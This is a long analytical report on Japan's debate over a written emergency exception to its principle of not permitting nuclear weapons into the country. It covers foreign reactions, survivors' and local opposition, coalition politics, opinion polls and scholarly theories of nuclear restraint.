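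Chinese state media have gone further. *Takaichi's claim on nuclear policy wording* (Sun, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a Chinese academic who calls the proposed rewording a cover for dismantling Japan's post-war nuclear restrictions. In December a university lecturer wrote in the same newspaper that Japan was using the exception to pursue nuclear arms and was one step away from having them.

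This confuses American weapons with Japanese ones, which the NPT would still forbid. Kuramitsu argues that stronger American deterrence might even make Japan less likely to want its own bomb. But China can reasonably ask whether a government that loosens one principle will keep the other two, especially since Japan has so much plutonium.

The diplomatic damage is hard to estimate because China has already protested so much. Relations were also poor because Takaichi had said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. Formal approval of the exception could still give Beijing a new excuse to refuse nuclear arms control talks and deflect criticism of its own build-up. Higashino expects Japan to lose credibility as an advocate of disarmament, which would harm Japan even if China did nothing.

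In November 2025, before the reports of a written exception, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that Russia had also signalled concern. The South Korean government does not seem to have commented publicly on the exception by early December 2026. Kuramitsu notes that Seoul has traditionally objected when Japan raised the possibility of revisiting the principles. But Seoul has welcomed an American missile submarine to Busan, so it would find it awkward to object to a similar visit to Yokosuka.

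### A port call during a Taiwan crisis

Suppose that in 2028 China blockades Taiwan and hints that it might use nuclear weapons against any country that interferes. The United States asks to bring a ballistic-missile submarine into Yokosuka for two days.

The prime minister would have only the Okada answer to guide her. She would probably consult the chief cabinet secretary and the foreign and defence ministers, then seek the cabinet's agreement. They would have to decide whether Japan could be safe without the visit. The submarine could strike China from the open ocean, so if they read Okada's condition strictly, they would refuse. But if they refused and Washington's request leaked, Beijing would learn that the allies had disagreed in the middle of a crisis. The prime minister might say yes mainly to avoid that.

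She would not need the Diet's approval, but members could question her about the submarine if she also asked them to let Japanese forces help defend American ships. People in Yokosuka could see the submarine arrive, and she would have to explain the visit within hours. If the United States refused as usual to say whether nuclear weapons were aboard, she would have to justify the visit without officially confirming that they were. Okada expected her government to stake its survival on the decision, but voters might have to wait until after the crisis to judge it.

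A written exception that only repeated Okada's words would leave the same ministers with the same choice. Adding criteria could change the result. Almost any American request would pass a loose test, such as whether a visit would strengthen deterrence, while a strict test would give the prime minister published grounds for refusing. An agreed procedure would let officials act faster, especially in dealing with local authorities, which Sankei listed among the unsettled questions, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets. But American commanders would also be more likely to ask, because they would know Japan had a way to approve their requests.

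Under either rule, she could instead suggest to Washington that the submarine surface in the Pacific outside Japanese waters, with Japanese officers aboard and photographers nearby, much as one did off Norway in 2024. China would see the allies working together, and the submarine could dive again at once.

Now suppose the crisis comes in 2036 and the new missile is in service. A damaged Virginia-class submarine heads for Yokosuka for repairs it needs before returning to sea. The port call has obvious military value, but the United States does not regard it as an introduction of nuclear weapons, so it makes no special request and does not reveal what the submarine is carrying. Unless the two governments have agreed on disclosure by then, the Japanese cabinet will have nothing to decide under the Okada answer or the written exception, and the prime minister will not know whether she needs to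 explain anything to the Diet.

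## Resistance: survivors, the bombed cities, parties and public opinion

Of the opponents of loosening the non-nuclear principles, only Komeito could have stopped a cabinet from doing it. Komeito was the LDP's coalition partner, and the government needed its consent to change the policy. It left the coalition in October 2025 in a dispute over political donations. Ishin, which wants to loosen the non-introduction principle, took its place.

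Survivors, local governments and voters can make the emergency exception embarrassing or politically damaging, but the cabinet doesn't need their agreement. Most voters tell pollsters they want to keep the three principles. Support looks weaker when they ask only about non-introduction, and there is little sign that the issue decides how people vote.

### The survivors' moral authority

In 1956 survivors of the atomic bombings (*hibakusha*) founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation of survivors' groups. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024 for its work towards a world without nuclear weapons. Survivors have no formal role in making policy, but they have influence because they lived through a nuclear attack, which makes it awkward for Japanese politicians to dismiss them as uninformed.

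AsiaNews' *As war rages in Ukraine, Abe reopens to debate over nuclear weapons* reports that survivors' associations held a press conference in March 2022 to condemn the idea of letting nuclear weapons into Japan. One representative said that people who had not experienced war must understand "the realities of war and nuclear weapons". The next day, apparently in response, Ishin dropped its demand for a review of the non-nuclear principles.

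The survivors probably contributed to Ishin's retreat, but it also helped a lot that Prime Minister Kishida had already rejected nuclear sharing and that Komeito and the Communists had defended the principles. Since November 2025 the survivors have had to argue against the government, which is much harder.

That month, Nihon Hidankyo issued a statement opposing a review of the principles, after Takaichi declined to say whether the next strategy would keep the pledge, according to Prensa Latina's *Japan* (2025). China Daily (2025) reported that a statement sent to Takaichi also asked her to write the principles into law. A cabinet could not change such a law alone, but opponents of a review lack the Diet majority needed to pass one.

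In August 2026, on its seventieth anniversary, the confederation accused the government of trying to change the principles and the constitution without enough discussion. Shigemitsu Tanaka, one of the three representatives who had accepted the Nobel prize, went further in October, calling any dilution of the principles or discussion of nuclear sharing "absolutely unacceptable" in Global Times' *Easing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles would send a dangerous signal* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state and had its own reasons for printing this, but Tanaka's position is close to what the confederation tells the Japanese government.

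The reports of a written exception in November 2026 drew sharper criticism. Satoshi Tanaka, who runs the secretariat of a liaison council of survivors' groups in Hiroshima, called the plan utterly absurd, according to a Kyodo report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. Hiroshi Harada, who heads a prefectural survivors' organisation there, complained that the government had not properly answered the survivors' earlier requests.

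Takeshi Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor in Nagasaki, gave Nagasaki Culture Telecasting two reasons for his opposition. He warned that once a government creates an exception, the exception gains power of its own. He also thought Japan would be much safer if it focused on preventing such an emergency, because each side's military build-up makes the other more suspicious.

Yamakawa's first point is the stronger one. The Okada answer allows an exception only if Japan cannot be defended any other way, and a later cabinet could relax that condition more easily than it could create an exception from nothing. His second point is good advice for the years before a crisis, but it doesn't cover what a prime minister should do if prevention fails. Yamakawa knows people will ask him about that, though he thinks the question gets too much attention.

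### What changes as the survivors die

The Health Ministry counted 99,130 officially recognised survivors at the end of March 2025, down from about 372,000 in 1981. It was the first time the number had fallen below 100,000. The survivors' average age was 86. In April 2026, Gensuikin, one of Japan's two main anti-nuclear organisations, wrote to Takaichi on their behalf.

The average survivor was therefore about six when the bombs fell. Yamakawa was eight or nine. Someone who was 18 at the time would now be about 99, so almost no one who experienced the bombings as an adult is still alive. Within about ten years, few people will be able to describe them from memory.

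After the last survivors die, Japan will still have recorded testimony, museums and volunteers who retell their stories. These can preserve what happened, but they can't replace survivors, who can answer Defence Minister Koizumi when he calls for a debate "without taboo" and whom the prime minister has to meet every August. Descendants and campaigners can continue to make the survivors' argument, but politicians can disagree with them as they would with any other lobby.

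If the survivors' authority has helped to keep nuclear weapons out, a government that waits to let them in will face less resistance than one that acts now. Because so much of its support is political, the non-introduction principle could weaken as its supporters die, whereas a rule in a statute would not.

### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the local assemblies

The mayors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki each read a peace declaration on the anniversary of their city's bombing, usually with the prime minister present. In 2025 Hiroshima's mayor, Kazumi Matsui, criticised the growing belief that countries need nuclear weapons for their defence. He asked the government to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and, in the meantime, to attend its first review conference as an observer. Nagasaki's mayor, Shiro Suzuki, also called for Japan to join the treaty and to uphold the three non-nuclear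 principles. That November, when reports appeared that the principles might be reviewed, he repeated his call to uphold them.

In 2025, Hiroshima Prefecture too asked the national government to at least observe the ban treaty's meetings. It also asked for work on security policies that could replace nuclear deterrence.

The cities had asked Tokyo to observe the treaty's review conference, but Japan stayed away, according to Inter Press Service's *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (2026). When the conference opened on 30 November 2026, 75 states had joined the treaty. Observing would not have required Japan to sign anything or give up American protection, so the cities failed to win even a small concession.

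The ceremonies put pressure on prime ministers to address the principles in front of survivors. In 2015 Abe left them out of his Hiroshima speech, then included them at Nagasaki three days later after criticism. In 2026 Takaichi was criticized in Hiroshima for not clearly promising to keep the principles in future, but still used similar wording in Nagasaki, according to Segye Ilbo's *日 국민 10명 중 6명 “비핵 3원칙 지켜야”*. A local reporter in Nagasaki asked her whether the government was still firmly committed to the principles and mentioned survivors' strong reaction to Koizumi's remarks, according to *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

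Local assemblies have also objected. Japanese law lets them send written opinions to the Diet and the government, neither of which has to act on them. Shimbun Akahata reported that the upper house accepted 286 opinions between Takaichi's taking office and the end of October 2026 that asked it to uphold the principles or made related requests. All but 15 arrived in 2026. A Global Times report on ifeng in early August cited a Kyodo count of 82 assemblies that wanted the government to keep the principles or make them law. Akahata's later cutoff and broader category may explain much of the difference.

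Japan has nearly 1,800 prefectural and municipal assemblies, so even on the higher figure, no more than about one in six has sent an opinion. That is a lot for one year, but Gensuikyo, the other main anti-nuclear organisation, says in a petition that about 90 per cent of local governments have at some time declared themselves nuclear-free. Evidently, assemblies find it easier to adopt a declaration that commits the town to very little than to confront a sitting government.

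Some cities have a more practical power because they manage their own ports. Since 1975 Kobe has asked visiting foreign warships for a certificate that they carry no nuclear weapons. The United States will not provide one, and its warships stayed away until March 2025, when Kobe admitted an American minesweeper without a certificate. The Foreign Ministry had said it had no reason to suspect nuclear weapons aboard. Kobe's rule also could not keep a submarine out of Yokosuka or Sasebo, where the US Navy has its own facilities under the security treaty.

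### Komeito's veto

Komeito joined the LDP in government in 1999 and stayed for 26 years, apart from a period when both were in opposition. Its main supporters belong to Soka Gakkai, a Buddhist organisation that has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1950s. The LDP often needed Komeito's seats to pass bills, and it relied on Soka Gakkai members to vote for LDP candidates in districts where Komeito did not compete.

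This gave Komeito a say even over documents that the Diet never voted on. The two parties negotiated the 2022 strategy before the cabinet approved it, and the LDP would have risked losing the next election if it had ignored its partner. Komeito told the LDP in March 2022 that Japan had to keep the principles, and the pledge stayed in the strategy that December despite Takaichi's objection.

Komeito rarely stopped a defence policy that the LDP badly wanted. In 2014 it accepted a limited right to fight in defence of allies, and in 2022 it accepted missiles that could strike enemy territory, both times after negotiating conditions. It also stayed in the coalition when Kishida confirmed the Okada answer. If it were still in government, it might have let Takaichi repeat that answer in the Diet but kept it out of the strategy, much as before.

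On 10 October 2025, Komeito's leader, Tetsuo Saito, announced that the party was leaving the coalition because the LDP would not accept its proposals on political donations. Takaichi needed another partner to become prime minister and found one in Ishin. Although the split was not over nuclear policy, in less than two weeks the LDP had replaced a partner that defended the non-introduction principle with one that had wanted to review it since 2022.

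Komeito has left the governing coalition and now has to protest from outside the government. Its Nagasaki branch held an emergency street meeting on 21 November 2026, and Saito told people in Hiroshima that an exception would make the three principles collapse, according to reports in the party newspaper relayed by ifeng. While Komeito was in the coalition, he could have said this to the prime minister in private and threatened to leave the government.

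### Party positions and seats

Takaichi's coalition was weak in the Diet when it took office, but in the lower-house election of February 2026 the LDP won 316 of the 465 seats. The Centrist Reform Alliance, which lower-house members of Komeito and the Constitutional Democratic Party had formed the month before, won only 49. The governing coalition is still in a minority in the upper house.

| Party | Position on the principles | Support, November 2026 |
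|---|---|---|
| LDP | Divided over the emergency exception | 21.9% |
| Democratic Party for the People | Its leader questioned a strict reading of the principles in 2022 | 3.2% |
| Komeito | Opposes an exception | 3.1% |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | Criticised the proposal for nuclear sharing in 2022 | 2.3% |
| Ishin | Wants a realistic review of non-introduction | 2.0% |
| Communist Party | Opposes an exception | 1.6% |
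| Social Democratic Party | Opposes any exception | 0.3% |

The support figures come from a Jiji Press survey of 13–16 November, in which 59.2 per cent of respondents supported no party. The Democratic Party for the People, the most popular opposition party in the survey, may not dependably oppose the exception. Its leader, Yuichiro Tamaki, wondered in 2022 whether deterrence could work if Japan interpreted the principles too strictly. The opposition parties Komeito, the Constitutional Democrats and the Centrist Reform Alliance have been discussing a merger, but only 20 per cent of respondents to an August NHK poll had high or some expectations of it, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *일본인 10명 중 6명은 “‘비핵 3원칙’ 지켜야 한다”*.

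The opposition has less power in the upper house than its majority there suggests. In November 2026 opposition parties brought a motion there against the education minister over a fundraising event. It failed by four votes, according to a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, and would not have forced him out even if it had passed. The opposition can delay bills, and could perhaps offer to pass one in return for concessions on the strategy, but the strategy itself never comes before the house.

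The February result also weakens the protection offered by the Atomic Energy Basic Act, which had looked much firmer. Under the constitution, the lower house can override the upper house on ordinary bills if two-thirds of the members present vote for a bill a second time. The LDP alone now holds more than two-thirds of the lower house's seats, so it could amend the Act without the upper house's consent, and opposition parties could no longer block the change. The government has not proposed this, and many LDP members would surely object.

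A bill to shrink the lower house could further weaken the principles' defenders. The ruling parties and the Democratic Party for the People want to abolish 31 of its proportional-representation seats. Komeito and the Communists depend heavily on those seats. In Jiji's survey, 57.7 per cent of respondents supported the cut and 14.4 per cent opposed it.

The most important remaining obstacle is the LDP itself. According to the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, Asahi reported that some members feared an exception would weaken the ideals behind the principles and increase tension with neighbouring countries. Their resistance may explain why the government turned to an exception as a compromise. Shimbun Akahata suspects that the government chose an exception because it thought changing the principles would be too difficult. If so, the critics have preserved the wording of the pledge, but an exception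 may still remove part of what it prohibits.

### The objection that the Diet should decide

Many opponents object to the procedure as well as the policy. They argue that one cabinet has no right to change three principles that the Diet has affirmed in resolutions since 1971, six times by Gensuikyo's count. Kawasaki stresses that the resolutions were unanimous. He thinks the government's expert panel should have reported first, and the Diet should have debated its advice before the cabinet decided anything.

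A Tokyo Shimbun editorial relayed by ifeng made a similar complaint, calling it extremely arrogant for one government to create an exception without full debate in the Diet. It also warned that the range of permitted weapons and the conditions for admitting them would gradually widen. At a Tokyo rally on 25 November, Tetsuo Kaneko, a co-chair of Gensuikin and former member of parliament, said politicians were increasingly settling major national policies by cabinet decision alone. Xinhua's *Japanese civic group holds rally against Takaichi gov't moves on nuclear policy* (2026) reports that he accused Takaichi of promoting the rule of law abroad while trying to escape legal limits at home.

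Kaneko's accusation goes too far, at least for port calls, because the non-introduction principle has never been a law. The government can also reply that it is keeping the principles and only writing down an answer that ministers have given the Diet since 2010 and that no resolution has rejected.

Earlier cases don't settle which procedure is right. In 1969 the lower house resolved that Japan would use space only for peaceful purposes, and governments interpreted this as ruling out military use. The Diet relaxed that restriction in 2008 by passing a new space law with support from the main opposition party. Both houses also called for strict control of arms exports in 1981, but Abe's cabinet replaced the export rules in 2014 by its own decision.

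The space case is the better model. A Diet debate would have made the government answer questions that the November reports left open, such as what counts as an emergency. Even supporters of an exception had reason to seek a Diet vote, because an exception that opposition parties had voted for would be more likely to survive a change of government.

Takaichi could claim a mandate from her February election victory, but the voters who supported her could not have known that they were supporting a written exception. Gensuikyo complains that she said nothing during the campaign about what the revised security documents would contain. Gensuikyo is partisan, but Takaichi was certainly still using her noncommittal formula months after the election.

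### What pollsters have asked

Polls on nuclear weapons in Japan cover several different questions, and newspapers often mix them up. A person might favour a debate on nuclear sharing but oppose sharing itself, or accept a two-day visit by an American submarine but be horrified by a Japanese bomb.

| Date | Pollster and sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Sankei and Fuji News Network, national telephone poll | Nuclear sharing | About 20% for discussion aimed at adopting it; 63% for discussing but not adopting it; 15% against discussing it |
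| August 2025 | Kyodo and its member newspapers | All three principles | 80% uphold |
| August 2025 | Asahi | All three principles | 69% agree or mostly agree with upholding them |
| September 2025 | University of Tokyo | All three principles | About 60% uphold |
| December 2025 | Nikkei | The non-nuclear principles | 46% keep; 39% review |
| December 2025 | Jiji, monthly face-to-face survey | Non-introduction only | 46.6% uphold; 28.2% review |
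| December 2025 | KSI, a research organisation | Debating a possible review | 56.6% in favour |
| January 2026 | Jiji, 2,000 people approached, 58.5% answered | A Japanese arsenal | 62.6% against; 16.7% for |
| June–July 2026 | Kyodo and its member newspapers, 3,000 people approached | All three principles | 76% uphold |
| June–July 2026 | The same survey | Nuclear sharing | 77% against |
| August 2026 | NHK, 1,205 people by telephone | All three principles | 59% keep; 33% review |

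The Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ reports the Asahi, University of Tokyo, Nikkei and KSI results in *Nhiều bài toán khi Nhật muốn nới lỏng 'ba nguyên tắc'*, an overview of the debate. The Kyodo group's 2026 figures come from the Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding 3 non-nuclear principles*, and its 2025 result comes from a Gensuikyo leaflet.

The wording of the questions helps explain the range of results. NHK asked what Japan should do with the three principles and offered "keep" and "review". A person who wants to bar a Japanese bomb but allow port calls by nuclear-armed American ships might choose either. Someone who chose "review" might want an inquiry without having decided what it should conclude. The 33 per cent figure for "review" therefore doesn't measure how many Japanese people want to let nuclear weapons in.

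In December 2025, Jiji Press asked about non-introduction alone, which made its poll the closest match to the government's plan. Fewer than half of respondents wanted to uphold the principle, but they clearly outnumbered those who wanted a review. About a quarter chose neither. This group could decide the outcome of a national debate, and the government would have a fair chance of persuading some of them.

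None of these polls asked about the choice described in the Okada answer, which is whether to admit a nuclear-armed American ship if Japan could not otherwise be defended. Support for that might be higher than for a general review, because respondents would be told that Japan is in danger. It might fall if they also learned that a ballistic-missile submarine can strike China from the open sea. Until a pollster asks the question with and without that information, neither side can fairly claim that the public agrees with it about the emergency exception.

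Views on nuclear-powered submarines are also easily confused with views on nuclear arms. In a Yomiuri poll of 13–15 November 2026, reported by United Daily News, 52 per cent opposed Japan's acquiring the submarines and 37 per cent were in favour. The submarines would carry conventional weapons, so the poll is weak evidence of opinion on nuclear arms. Protesters often oppose both together. Global Times' *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (2026) reports a petition with 47,000 signatures, but it was against the submarines.

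### Is the taboo fading?

Four polls from August to December 2025 found different levels of support for the non-nuclear principles. The Kyodo group found that 80 per cent wanted to uphold them in August, Asahi found 69 per cent that month, the University of Tokyo about 60 per cent in September, and Nikkei 46 per cent in December. Because each figure comes from a different pollster, the 34-point gap between the first and last may not mean that support collapsed.

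But the graph would be misleading because Japanese pollsters can get very different answers about the same thing. At the end of November 2026, United Daily News reported that Mainichi had put approval of Takaichi's cabinet at 41 per cent. Nikkei's figure from the same weekend was 60 per cent, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Thủ tướng Takaichi tái lập kỳ tích tỉ lệ ủng hộ*. Mainichi sent questionnaires to smartphone users, whereas Nikkei telephoned people at random. When two pollsters differ by 19 points on a simple question about the prime minister, it is risky to compare pollsters on a complicated question about nuclear policy.

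It is safer to compare results from the same pollster. In the Kyodo group's surveys, the share who want to uphold the principles fell from 80 to 76 per cent between 2025 and 2026. The decline may be real, but it is small, and it came in a year when the prime minister would not promise to keep the principles and her defence minister called for a debate. Support for joining the ban treaty fell similarly in the group's surveys, from 60 to 55 per cent. If support for the principles kept falling by four points a year, it would reach half in about six more years, but two surveys are too few to show whether it will.

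Opposition to nuclear sharing looks even steadier. In the March 2022 poll, about 78 per cent rejected sharing, counting both those who wanted to discuss it and those who did not. In 2026 the Kyodo group found 77 per cent against. The pollsters and questions differ, so the close match is partly luck. But if many people had come to support sharing because of the war in Ukraine and China's build-up, the two figures would probably be further apart.

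The growing nuclear threat has not persuaded most people to give up the principles either. In NHK's August poll, 75 per cent thought the threat of nuclear weapons being used was growing and 59 per cent wanted to keep the principles, so at least 34 per cent must have held both views. Some of them may see the growing danger as a reason to keep nuclear weapons out.

The public's reluctance to discuss nuclear policy has weakened. In March 2022, more than four-fifths of people were willing to discuss nuclear sharing, and a majority in the KSI poll favoured debating a review of the principles. According to Tuổi Trẻ, the American research institute CSIS observes that most of Japan's public argument is still about whether to have a discussion. Politicians such as Koizumi can therefore call for a debate at little risk, but they are less justified in treating willingness to debate as support for the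 change they want.

### Whether voters will punish the government

According to the same newspaper, the Carnegie Endowment, another American research institute, thinks Takaichi may not be taking a large political risk. Carnegie points out that anti-American and anti-nuclear feeling has changed greatly since the postwar decades. The polls suggest a simpler reason why the risk may be small, which is that people can oppose a policy without caring enough about it to vote against the government.

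In Jiji Press's January 2026 survey, 57.6 per cent of Prime Minister Takaichi's own supporters opposed a Japanese nuclear arsenal and 21.8 per cent supported one. Jiji asked the question after reports that an official in her office wanted Japan to have nuclear weapons. Most of her supporters disagreed with the official but still backed her.

In November 2026, Nikkei found that 77 per cent of people aged 39 or under approved of her cabinet, compared with 49 per cent of those aged 60 or over. She therefore depends least on the voters most likely to remember a time when survivors were numerous. This doesn't show that young people want to change nuclear policy, since they may like her for other reasons.

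Polls do not clearly show that reports of the emergency exception lowered the cabinet's approval among the over-sixties. Nikkei found a seven-point fall in that age group in the month that newspapers reported the exception, but Yomiuri, which also polled after the first reports, found no change. The education minister's fundraising was also in the news at the time. Mainichi thought this might have hurt the cabinet, and 63 per cent of its respondents wanted him to resign.

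Street protests show that a smaller group cares a great deal. Global Times' *Koizumi uses China, Russia as pretext to adjust nuclear policy* (2026) cites Xinhua's count of nearly 10,000 people outside the Diet on 30 October 2026, opposing the government's nuclear and military plans. Chinese state media have an interest in making such crowds sound large. Even if the count is right, the protesters would need to worry LDP politicians in marginal seats to change policy, and most people in a central Tokyo crowd would not have voted for the LDP anyway.

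The election schedule also favors the government. If the cabinet approves the exception in December 2026, voters can react in the nationwide local elections of April 2027, where Komeito and the Communists are fairly strong. But no national election is due until the summer of 2028, when half of the upper house is up for election, and the lower house can sit until early 2030 unless the prime minister dissolves it. By the 2028 election, most people will probably be thinking about prices, taxes or a more recent scandal.

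An actual port call could provoke a much larger reaction than a sentence in a strategy document. But Okada's idea that the government would stake its survival on the decision means less when two-thirds of the lower house supports the prime minister. She could easily survive a no-confidence vote and wait years before facing voters.

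## Why Japan has held back, and what has weakened the restraint

By early December 2026 Japan had no nuclear weapons and was not building any, but its government was considering a written exception to the non-introduction principle, the ban on letting an ally bring them into the country. Most theories of Japanese restraint try to explain why Japan has never built a bomb, and they are less useful for explaining its policy on American ships carrying nuclear weapons into its ports. The principle probably weakened because Komeito, which had defended it inside the government, left the ruling coalition in October 2025, and a prime minister who disliked the principle took office eleven days later.

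### Five things that can happen to a pledge

When a pledge becomes inconvenient, a government can:

1. keep it, in wording and in practice;
2. keep the wording but fail to observe it;
3. narrow it by adding exceptions;
4. reinterpret it, so that the same words no longer cover what the government wants to do;
5. repeal it.

Narrowing the non-introduction principle is easy to confuse with reinterpreting it. Japan would narrow the principle if it declared that nuclear-armed ships may dock in an emergency, since it would still accept that docking counts as introduction. Adopting the American view that a port call is not introduction would reinterpret the principle and allow such ships to dock at any time.

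The list is only roughly ordered from best to worst, because a cabinet that hides a breach for decades may damage a pledge more than one that openly adds a strict exception.

| Principle | Record up to 1991 | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not possessing | Kept | Kept |
| Not producing | Kept | Kept |
| Not permitting introduction | Wording kept but, on Japan's own reading, not observed | Narrowed orally by the Okada answer since 2010; written exception under consideration |

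Japan has kept the ban on production despite pressure to test its limits. Hiromi Arisawa, who sat on the Atomic Energy Commission for seventeen years, said in 1972 that people had repeatedly pressed the commissioners to allow basic research on making a bomb. He always refused, as Hymans recounts in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011). Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, suggest that the Atomic Energy Basic Act was clearer before the Diet revised it in 2012. The revision added national security to the aims of nuclear safety but kept the limit to peaceful purposes.

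Sato himself did not treat the non-introduction principle as absolute. He came to call his pledge "unnecessary" when it complicated the talks on Okinawa, according to Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*. In November 1969, within two years of announcing the principle, he and Nixon secretly signed an agreement that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back in an emergency, and Sato kept it from the Diet.

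### The American alliance

Scholars who credit the alliance with restraining Japan disagree about how it does so. Debs and Monteiro, in *Nuclear Politics*, argue that a state wants the bomb only when it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally. On this view, China's build-up should not push Japan towards a bomb as long as Japan trusts the United States. But Debs and Monteiro warned that if the Trump administration reduced its commitment to allies while taking a more aggressive line with nuclear-armed adversaries, one ally after another would seek nuclear weapons. They thought the administration's change of course was most visible in Northeast Asia.

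The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that an ally that depends on American protection will give up its nuclear plans if Washington threatens to withdraw that protection. He would therefore expect Japan not to build a bomb, even in a more dangerous region, as long as it needs the United States and the United States objects.

Lanoszka finds this puzzling, because fear of losing American protection is what makes an ally want the bomb. A threat might still work on an ally that would be exposed during the years it took to build one. He argues that allies judge the American promise mainly by the conventional forces stationed near them, more than by tactical nuclear weapons. They begin to explore building a bomb when the United States makes large troop withdrawals without their agreement, or seems about to. If he is right, American troops in Japan reassure the Japanese government more than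 a visiting submarine could.

Japan's response to China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, fits the alliance explanation fairly well. The government said little in public, partly because the Tokyo Olympics had just begun. Sato, who became prime minister the next month, held closed cabinet discussions about whether to start a weapons programme. In January 1965 he told President Lyndon Johnson that if the Chinese communists had nuclear weapons, the Japanese should have them too. Johnson renewed the American commitment to Japan's security. In 1967, the year he announced the three principles, Sato asked Johnson to repeat that commitment.

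Japan came to seriously doubt the US commitment to defend it only later, after Johnson scaled back the war in Vietnam in 1968 and Nixon began withdrawing troops from Asia. Sato's government commissioned studies of whether Japan could and should build nuclear weapons, and in 1969 it made centrifuges for enriching uranium a national priority. Japan thus kept its pledge not to build a bomb while preparing for the possibility that the alliance would fail.

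*In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, a 2017 Tufts University dissertation, uses this period to challenge the simplest version of the alliance explanation, that a signed treaty is enough to restrain an ally. It groups Japan with South Korea and Taiwan as states that went some way towards nuclear weapons despite their American guarantees. This is a good objection to that version but a weaker one to Lanoszka, who expects allies to lose faith in a treaty when the troops behind it leave.

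North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had less effect. Abe, who had been prime minister for two weeks, said Japan would keep the three principles, and the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, flew to Tokyo to repeat the American promise to protect Japan. Scholars have disagreed about how close Japan came to changing course. In a passage that Hymans quotes, Richard Samuels concluded that the government had shown itself willing to acquire the bomb but had chosen American protection "for now". Hughes, in *Why Japan will not go nuclear (yet)* (2007), found negligible support for a Japanese arsenal and found that ministries were trying to consolidate the protection Japan already had. Hughes has the better evidence, because it shows the ministries working to maintain the alliance.

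These scholars were all explaining why allies do or do not build nuclear weapons. But the United States would not punish Japan for admitting nuclear-armed American ships, and an anxious Japanese government might admit them, hoping to tie the United States more closely to its defence. The alliance can therefore help keep Japan from building a bomb while giving it a reason to loosen the non-introduction principle.

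### Aversion to nuclear weapons

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald developed the idea of a nuclear taboo to explain why no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. A taboo in her sense attaches bad consequences to an act and also makes people reluctant to weigh its advantages at all. She wrote mainly about American leaders and the use of nuclear weapons, so applying her idea to a ban on owning or hosting them extends it beyond her main subject.

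Many writers attribute Japan's restraint to a "nuclear allergy", an aversion that comes from the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If they are right, new threats should make little difference while the aversion remains strong. Change would come slowly, as people who remember the bombings die, and politicians would avoid the subject in the meantime.

The secrecy surrounding American nuclear weapons in Japan supports this explanation. If Japanese voters had not cared, Sato would have had no reason to hide his 1969 promise, and later governments would have had no reason to hide the port calls. In December 2025, the government quickly disowned an official's call for a Japanese bomb, which also fits this explanation.

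But Japanese leaders have often weighed the advantages of nuclear weapons. Lanoszka recounts that in March 1973 Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka told the Diet that nuclear weapons were offensive and therefore unconstitutional. The next day his government said that tactical ones were constitutional. Tanaka also told Nixon that he had warned the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, not to be too rough with Japan because it was quite capable of making nuclear weapons. Samuels and Schoff describe Japanese strategists as ambivalent. The LDP's 2022 discussion of nuclear sharing focused largely on military usefulness, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo. The aversion seems to have limited what leaders could say and do in public much more than what they considered in private.

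### Veto players and economic interests

Hymans calls the people and institutions that would have to agree to a radical change in Japan's nuclear policy "veto players." He argues that the more of them there are, the less a change of mood among top politicians matters.

In the mid-1950s the politician Yasuhiro Nakasone wanted to put nuclear policy under the prime minister's control, partly so that a later prime minister could move quickly to build a bomb. But industry soon won a share in the decisions, and the Atomic Energy Commission became independent enough to refuse the requests that Arisawa described. By 2011 Hymans also counted the economy ministry and the governors of prefectures with nuclear sites among those with a share in the decisions, and he counted the electricity companies and the reactor manufacturers separately. He predicted that Japan could not decide quickly or quietly to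 build a bomb, however popular the idea became.

Hymans also explains Japan's plutonium without assuming that Japan is preparing for a bomb. Governors will not accept permanent stores of nuclear waste. As long as Japan plans to reuse its spent fuel, the electricity companies can call it a resource and keep it in temporary stores. If Japan dropped the plan, the fuel would become waste and there would be nowhere to put it. The plutonium would be just as useful to a government that wanted weapons, but this explanation makes the stockpile weaker evidence of intent.

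Some of his veto players have changed since 2011. He expected the manufacturers to oppose a bomb because it would ruin their exports, and his main example was Toshiba, which had bought the American reactor company Westinghouse. Toshiba sold Westinghouse in 2018, so it now has less foreign business to protect.

Hymans argues that veto players should be counted separately for each area of policy. Of those he lists, only national politicians control whether an American warship docks at Yokosuka. To allow it, a prime minister needs the support of only her cabinet, her party and any coalition partner whose departure could bring her down. His method therefore implies that the bans on possession and production should be hard to change, and that the non-introduction principle should become fragile once Komeito leaves the coalition. This is roughly what happened, but Gerzhoy could explain the same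 pattern by Washington's objection to a Japanese bomb and its lack of objection to its own ships docking in Japan.

Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that governments whose supporters depend on foreign trade and investment tend to avoid nuclear weapons, because a bomb programme would frighten investors and invite sanctions. Governments that favour self-sufficiency have less to lose. She would expect Japan, which has depended on trade since the Second World War, to stay restrained even when threats rise, unless its rulers turned away from the world economy.

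Her explanation fits Japan's long refusal to build a bomb, but it does little to account for the emergency exception, since Ishin is no more hostile to foreign trade than Komeito was. A port call might cost Japan some business with China, but it would not isolate the country economically.

### 2022 and 2025–2026 compared

The government quickly rejected nuclear sharing in 2022 but was interested in an emergency exception four years later. The two proposals were different, so these decisions conflict less than they seem to.

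| | 2022 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Russia invades Ukraine; China and North Korea expand their arsenals | Both arsenals larger; Russia, China and North Korea cooperate more closely |
| Doubt about Washington | Biden will not send troops to Ukraine | Trump is back in office and in dispute with allies over trade and defence |
| Prime minister | Kishida, who defended the principles | Takaichi, who had called non-introduction unrealistic |
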